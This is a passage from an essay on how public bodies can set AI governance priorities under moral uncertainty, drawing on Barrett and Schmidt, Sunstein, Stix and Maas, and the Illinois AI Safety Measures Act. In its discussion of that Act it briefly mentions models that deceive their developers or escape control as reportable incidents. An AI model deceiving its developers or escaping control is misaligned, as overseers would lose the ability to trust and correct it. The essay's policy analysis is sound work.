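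Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, conclude that moral uncertainty supports the related principle that governments should enforce only laws they can justify to every reasonable person. They treat this principle as weighty but not absolute, so governments may override it when the moral stakes are high. They add that following a rule may give better results than judging each case afresh. For example, a government might do best to adopt a rule against torture even if torture were justified in some rare case. The director could likewise commit herself in advance to holding hearings, with a short written list of emergencies in which she may act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

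### Trying the rules on a budget

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that applies these rules to charitable funding. Users choose moral outlooks, give each a number of delegates and select a rule. The tool scores 19 hypothetical projects by whom they help, how much they help and how likely they are to succeed.

In one test, the team modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, in line with a 2019 survey of the movement. They could fund nine projects, three each on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. The team kept the delegates and projects the same and changed only the decision rule. Following the most likely outlook sent the money to the projects on catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness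 divided it between AI safety and the welfare of farmed shrimp, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting, Nash bargaining and the market approach spread the money much more widely.

The results also depended on factual assumptions. One project, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for safety laws by warning the public about threats to humanity's survival. At first it did badly under most rules. When the team multiplied its assumed benefits by ten, it became a favourite under both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though not under approval voting. In the agency example, a tenfold increase didn't affect bargaining because it applied to every longtermist score, which changed only the unit. The increase here made one project more valuable relative to its rivals, and bargaining should take that into account.

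These results show how sensitive an allocation can be, but they are poor evidence of what anyone should fund. The projects are invented, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its scores may suit consequentialists better than people who think in terms of duties and permissions. *Navigating bioethical disagreements* applies the tool to hypothetical public health projects and gives them all effects of roughly the same size, so that only differences in values affect the result. The director could likewise agree on one set of factual estimates before trying different credences. Rethink Priorities has also started a Cross-Cause Fund for real donations, with a model that covers uncertainty about AI and combines several ethical views.

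### Can a rule be morally neutral?

People turn to these rules because they can't settle a moral question, but choosing a rule seems to raise another. Fairness seems a poor reason to give the standards equal influence, because we owe fairness to people, and MacAskill and colleagues agree that nobody can be unfair to a theory. They defend equal influence as a way to avoid bias when theories have no common unit. Someone who thinks the theories do have a common unit will see equal influence as a bias towards theories with low stakes.

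A rule for choosing between standards also includes an attitude to risk. Suppose the director finds two theories equally plausible, and one ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst while the other ranks them C, B, A. The Borda rule scores all three equally, but a cautious person would choose B because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here, but how much risk an official may take with other people's lives is itself a moral question.

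The director could assign credences to the rules and combine their answers, but she would then need a rule for combining them, a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. Barrett and Schmidt acknowledge this regress and think there are plausible replies to it. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject this approach because they think what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident she is in it. On their view, if violations have absolute priority, a director who moves 15 staff has acted wrongly even if she calculated carefully.

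That may be so, but the director can't follow a theory merely because it is true when she doesn't know which one is. She can still reason well or badly about what she believes. If one option is worse than another under every standard she takes seriously, choosing it would be unreasonable. This principle assumes very little moral theory, but a careless method can still violate it. *Accounting for Context (2026)* proves that certain rules can violate it when a person's credences shift with the context. Suppose plan A scores 90 under longtermism and 20 under rights, while plan B scores 100 and 30. B is better under both. But if the director considers only longtermism when she scores A and only rights when she scores B, A wins by 90 to 30. She should therefore fix her credences before she looks at the options.

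Beyond that, the objection is correct. No rule is neutral, and the director should say which one she used and why. She can also check how much the choice of rule matters. Every rule in the table above supports moving at least 15 staff, so she can justify the first 15 moves without choosing between them, unless she splits the expected-harm standard and follows the theory she thinks most likely, or gives absolute priority to rights. The rules differ on whether to move the other 15 investigators. Before she moves them, she could find out which complaints they would have to drop and what the first 15 testers have found.

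## What should a public body do when people disagree about the standard?

The director of the invented agency may be satisfied with her reasoning and still lack the right to act on it. Moving 15 of her 30 investigators to misuse tests had the highest weighted average of the standards' scores. Suppose she retires, and her successor's credences are 0.2 in the expected-harm standard, 0.1 in the longtermist standard and 0.7 in the rights standard, the last being twice hers. With the same scores, the weighted averages are now 80 for moving nobody, 68 for moving 15 and 26 for moving all 30. He therefore sends the 15 back to discrimination complaints, although no law has changed and nobody has learned anything new about the work.

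A private donor may change course like this with her own money, but an official spends money the state has collected from people whose credences differ. Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that a main purpose of the rule of law is to stop officials in certain roles from deciding by their own deep theories of what is right or good. He is writing mostly about judges, and he leaves legislators free to argue from such theories. A member of parliament may therefore defend a budget by appealing to 10¹⁶ future lives, but the director who carries it out needs reasons that parliament has given her, and those are often vague. Sunstein notes that legislators often settle on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to work out what they require.

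The director could use the public's credences instead of her own. Barrett and Schmidt consider this, but leave open whose beliefs to include and how to combine them. They also consider asking which credences it is rational to hold. That might rule out high confidence in a deeply racist view, but it would still allow a wide range of views on rights and future people, so the director's credences and her successor's could probably both count as rational.

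### Laws that no reasonable person rejects

Public reason liberals, a group of political philosophers, hold that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person, even when those people disagree. They call this the *public justification principle*. Consensus liberals among them count only reasons to which all reasonable people give some weight. Convergence liberals let each person rely on her own reasons, so a law that makes developers test their models could be justified to one citizen who wants fewer deaths next year and to another who wants humanity to last.

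Barrett and Schmidt ask whether someone who is unsure about morality should want governments to follow this principle. They begin with an argument they find, in outline, in the work of John Rawls and Gerald Gaus. If at least one reasonable person is right about whether any given law is justified, then a government that enforces only laws no reasonable person rejects will never enforce an unjustified one. Barrett and Schmidt think this isn't enough, because such a government would also fail to enforce many good laws, and the argument leaves out how bad each kind of mistake would be.

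They add four considerations. First, when a reasonable person rejects a law, there is a significant chance that she is right. Second, public reason liberals may be correct that imposing such a law is disrespectful or damages trust, and no plausible theory counts public justification as bad in itself. Third, many theories include a presumption against coercion, but none treats a failure to coerce as wrong in itself. Fourth, the bar for public justification can be low, because on many versions of the principle a law is justified to someone if she thinks it better than no law, even if she would have written it very differently.

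A hypothetical example shows why the low bar matters. An official has 0.8 credence that a law does a modest amount of good, worth 10 points, and 0.2 credence in the objectors' view that it wrongs people. Enforcing the law scores 8 − 4 = 4 if the objectors consider the wrong minor, worth 20 points, but 8 − 20 = −12 if they consider it grave, worth 100 points. A law that fails even a low bar is usually one that some reasonable person considers gravely wrong, so the official has good reason not to enforce it.

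But if the law's supporters think it would prevent a disaster worth 1,000 points, the score is 800 − 20 = 780, and she should enforce it despite the grave objection. Barrett and Schmidt's example is a tax on meat, which people who deny that animals matter may reject. Factory farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so even a 5% credence that this is wrong makes it a disaster in expectation. The same problem arises with people in other countries and in the far future. Barrett and Schmidt refuse to label as unreasonable everyone who denies that future people matter, because philosophers seriously defend that view. Instead, they weaken the principle so that it weighs more heavily when more people object to a law and when their objections are stronger, and so that a government may override it when the stakes are high enough.

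This result is awkward for AI priorities. People disagree about whether future generations count at all, and that kind of disagreement permits an override, so a longtermist official could find grounds for one in every budget.

The principle also loses some of its support when a government is deciding how to assign staff. A government can decline to pass a law, but forty engineers will be working on something whatever it decides, so leaving them where they are is also a decision. Barrett and Schmidt write mainly about coercive laws, though they think much of their argument applies to other state action. The presumption against coercion doesn't help here, because neither assignment is more coercive than the other. Their advice to avoid what some reasonable people consider disastrous still applies, and it favours a compromise that everyone finds acceptable, even if nobody ranks it first.

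### Disagreement about justification itself

The philosopher Steven Wall applied the principle to itself in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002). As Bajaj (2017) summarises the objection, the idea that laws must be justifiable to all reasonable citizens is itself "intensely controversial" among people who seem reasonable, so it fails its own test.

One reply is that the principle is a test for coercive laws and not itself a law. Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, accepts this reply but thinks a later argument of Wall's still leaves a dilemma. In his example, Becky supports a law that makes car owners fit cleaner exhaust technology at their own expense. She believes it passes the test because every citizen who knew the science would prefer it to no law. Colin accepts the test but thinks that Becky assumes too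 much about what citizens would believe, and that some would find the cost too high. If the government enacts the law, it imposes on people something Colin thinks they have good reason to reject, which the principle was supposed to prevent. If it waits until everyone agrees that a law passes the test, it may never enact any.

Billingham argues that the government should follow the correct account of public justification even if some citizens disagree with it. The government has to respect their values, but doesn't have to defer to their beliefs about what makes a law legitimate. This prevents paralysis, but somebody still has to decide which account is correct. Barrett and Schmidt avoid that step by allowing for uncertainty about the principle too, so that even people who doubt it give it some weight. Their answer seems more useful to a public body, because nobody has to settle the philosophical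 argument first. But it relies on a method for handling uncertainty that people also dispute.

The problem may come up less often than it seems. Most people who support a law have several reasons for it, and those reasons rarely include a theory of public justification.

### The same measure for different reasons

Sunstein uses the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases where people agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on the deeper principle. People who want to protect endangered species may believe that we have duties to nature, that ecosystems depend on them, or that an obscure plant could yield a medicine. They can vote for the same law without settling which of them is right. The losers also lose less, because nobody has declared their whole outlook false.

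Sunstein's best example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set the sentences that would best deter crime, but no data linked small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission therefore based its guidelines mainly on the average of judges' past sentences. Sunstein admits that this may have preserved past ignorance or prejudice. An AI institute that starts each budget from last year's shares has the same problem, because a starting point that everyone can accept still favours whoever did well last year.

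In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to researchers who worry about present AI systems and those who worry about much more advanced ones. They name four areas where both groups could support the same policies: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, and protection of citizens from hidden manipulation. For example, one researcher may fear that criminals will use published research to exploit vulnerable people, while another may fear that open publication will eventually spread dangerous advanced systems. Both could support reviewing research before publication.

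Stix and Maas argue that a united community has more influence on policy. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to shared, concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty, while a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 may have cost the field political support. A few chosen cases can't establish that unity made the difference, though legislators plausibly pay less attention to experts who attack each other.

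They acknowledge that an agreement may break down when the technology changes, because nobody worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the wording is sloppy, people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that gives no guidance on what to do.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of the most advanced models, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes its sponsors as broadly bipartisan. Pritzker spoke of guardrails for "responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*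 (2026). None of the five standards is framed in those terms, but people can support a law without sharing the governor's reason for signing it.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Developers must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, as in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must separately alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

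| Standard | Reason to support the reports and audits | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Records of failures improve estimates of risk | Proof that a company's safety plan prevents harm |
| Longtermist | Early warning of models that deceive their developers or escape control | A ban on releasing a dangerous model |
| Procedural | An elected legislature passed the Act, and the state must report on incidents every year from 2029 | Public access to the incident reports themselves |
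| Representation | Any member of the public can report an incident | A duty to review what the public reports |
| Rights | Published audits may help injured people to show that a company was at fault | Discrimination, wrongful refusals of benefits and a right to sue under the Act |

All five standards give some reason to support these measures, but the support is weaker than the middle column suggests. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company could comply perfectly with a weak plan. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which helps, but people who want less harm need someone to judge whether the plan itself is good.

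The rights standard fits least well. The Act's critical incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but not software that rejects applicants because of their race. Nearly everyone may agree that companies should report incidents without agreeing on what an incident is, which is the vagueness Stix and Maas warn about. A register that also took reports of wrongful decisions would have a much better claim to support from all five standards.

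Whistleblower protection comes closer to general support, because hidden evidence makes every standard harder to apply. But the Act protects only employees who work on critical safety incidents, and only if they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act. An engineer who reports racial bias in a model has to rely on other laws for protection.

### When everyone supports the register and nobody can read it all

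These measures attract wide support partly because they take little from other priorities. The companies pay for the audits, and the largest developers share the state's cost of running the Act. Someone who gives absolute priority to victims has no reason to object as long as the measures don't divert money or investigators from victims.

People who voted together for the broader register will disagree about which reports to investigate first once its staff is fixed. Suppose a country creates the register and gives it ten analysts, who each work 200 days a year. In the first year they receive 50 reports of dangerous model behaviour, which take 20 days each to investigate, and 2,000 reports of wrongful decisions, which take two days each. Investigating them all would take 5,000 days, and the analysts have 2,000. If they start with the dangerous models, they can investigate all 50 reports and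 then 500 of the wrongful decisions. If they start with the wrongful decisions, they can investigate 1,000 of them and none of the reports about models.

A fee on developers could pay for another 15 analysts, if enough qualified people exist, but it can't give a parliamentary committee more time. If the committee can finish only one AI bill before an election, it has to leave either incident reporting or a right to appeal against automated decisions for the next parliament, even if all its members want both.

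### A procedure for dividing what is fixed

A public body can't end this disagreement, but it can prevent one official from quietly settling it according to their own credences. The steps below use the example of the institute with forty engineers.

1. *State the benchmark before judging the shift.* The institute might aim to prevent the most serious harm to residents over ten years while leaving no well-founded rights complaint unexamined for more than six months. The procedural standard supports this, because outsiders can then check the institute's decisions. Someone who cares only about preventing harm may object that new evidence could make the benchmark obsolete.
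2. *Separate disputed facts from disputed values.* Technical staff estimate how many violations and deaths each team prevents, and parliament or a board that it appoints decides how to weigh them. The expected-harm and longtermist standards need those estimates. A supporter of the rights standard may object that staff already make a value judgment when they record a case as an error instead of as discrimination.
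3. *Work out the decision under each standard.* People who hold each standard should write its case, since opponents tend to write a feeble one. The representation standard supports this if the writers include people whom the decision affects. Someone certain of one standard will think the other four cases a waste of time.
4. *Guarantee a minimum for present rights and for catastrophic risk.* Parliament might reserve six engineers to examine the gravest complaints and ten to test every major new model. The rights and longtermist standards both support some protection against a hostile majority, though people who give either concern absolute priority will find the minimum too small. The expected-harm standard objects whenever a reserved engineer could prevent more harm elsewhere.
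5. *Divide the rest openly.* The board votes in public on where the other 24 engineers should work. This satisfies the procedural standard, and also the representation standard if affected people have a real voice on the board. The expected-harm and longtermist standards object if the vote ignores the estimates.
6. *Publish the reasons and any conflicts of interest.* The institute says who met the director and who pays its advisers. All five standards have reason to support this, but the expected-harm and longtermist standards would make an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon.
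7. *Set a review date.* The procedural standard requires a chance to revise decisions, and a year of results should improve the estimates. A longtermist may worry that yearly reviews favour work with quick results, and a supporter of the rights standard that basic protections shouldn't come up for renewal.

Parliament has to set the minimum in the fourth step, or the director's own credences will decide it. Reasonable people will also dispute the procedure itself, so Wall's objection applies to it too. A fair test is the low bar Barrett and Schmidt describe, which is whether each of these people would prefer the procedure to having none and leaving the choice to whoever happens to be director. A campaigner for wronged claimants who wants all forty engineers may well accept a guaranteed six, since the next director could give her none. She has less reason to accept if she already knows the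 director is on her side.

### What the procedure costs

Compromise can reward people for exaggerating. Suppose one group wants 16 of the 24 unreserved engineers to audit software and another wants only 6, and the board picks the midpoint, 11. If the first group asks for all 24, the midpoint rises to 15. If the second group then asks for none, the midpoint falls to 12, and neither group is telling the board what it thinks. Sunstein mentions this kind of strategic bargaining in a footnote but leaves it for others to study.

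The board can remove most of the incentive to exaggerate by taking the middle request instead of the average. If five members ask for 4, 6, 10, 16 and 18 auditors, the middle request is 10. It stays at 10 if the member who wants 16 demands 24, while the average rises from 10.8 to 12.4. But this makes it more important who sits on the board. A company that got two friendly members added, each asking for no auditors, would lower the middle request to 6. The rule also ignores how much each member has at stake, which may count against it under the representation standard.

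The procedure also takes time, and the old allocation continues in the meantime. In the invented agency, moving 30 investigators prevented 10 expected deaths a year but allowed 300 more violations. Delaying the move by three months for a hearing therefore prevents 75 violations but allows 2.5 more expected deaths. People who prefer the present allocation gain from every extra consultation, so the board needs a deadline. The two guaranteed teams could start work at once, while the argument over the other 24 engineers continues.

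The institute sometimes has to act before a review because some harms can't be undone. It can send an engineer back to audits after a bad year, but it can't reverse deaths from an engineered pathogen. The years the Dutch children spent in care can't be restored either, so irreversibility doesn't always favour work on catastrophic risk. Barrett and Schmidt's exception for very high stakes supports giving the institute some power to act first. Parliament could let the director move up to ten of the unreserved engineers immediately. She would have to publish her evidence within a week, and the move would lapse after 90 days unless the board renewed it.

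For the very worst harms, even a review comes too late, because nobody may be left to hold it. A parliament that takes such a risk seriously should enlarge the guaranteed testing team in advance. It should also remember that rebuilding a team of auditors may take a year, even though a director can break one up in a day.

### How to word a charge of capture

If the institute has published a benchmark, a critic can judge it by that benchmark even when others don't share her own standard. Suppose the director moves ten engineers from work on hiring software to weapons tests, and complaints start taking nine months instead of the promised six. The critic could write that the institute has missed its own target, that a company privately asked for the move to protect its hiring product, and that a draft plan from the previous week shows the engineers would otherwise have stayed. Readers who think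 the target is foolish can still check the other two claims.

Often she will have less evidence than that. If she knows only that the company met the director and that the engineers then moved, she should say that the company had access others lacked and that the move was wrong by the rights standard, without calling it capture. It also helps to admit which standard would approve of the move. A critic who writes that the tests may save more lives, but that the institute owed an answer to the people already waiting, shows where she and the director disagree. If her real complaint is about the benchmark, she should argue against it, unless she has evidence that a special interest got it written to suit itself.

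The Illinois Act shows how careful the wording may have to be. State officials must review the incident reports that developers send and may, but need not, review those from the public. Suppose that in 2028 they read every report from developers and none from anyone else, after developers had privately urged them to save time. A critic couldn't say that the officials had broken the law, but she could say that, by the representation standard, they had shut out the people most likely to notice an injury. To call this capture, she would also need evidence that the developers wanted those reports to go unread and that the officials would otherwise have read them.
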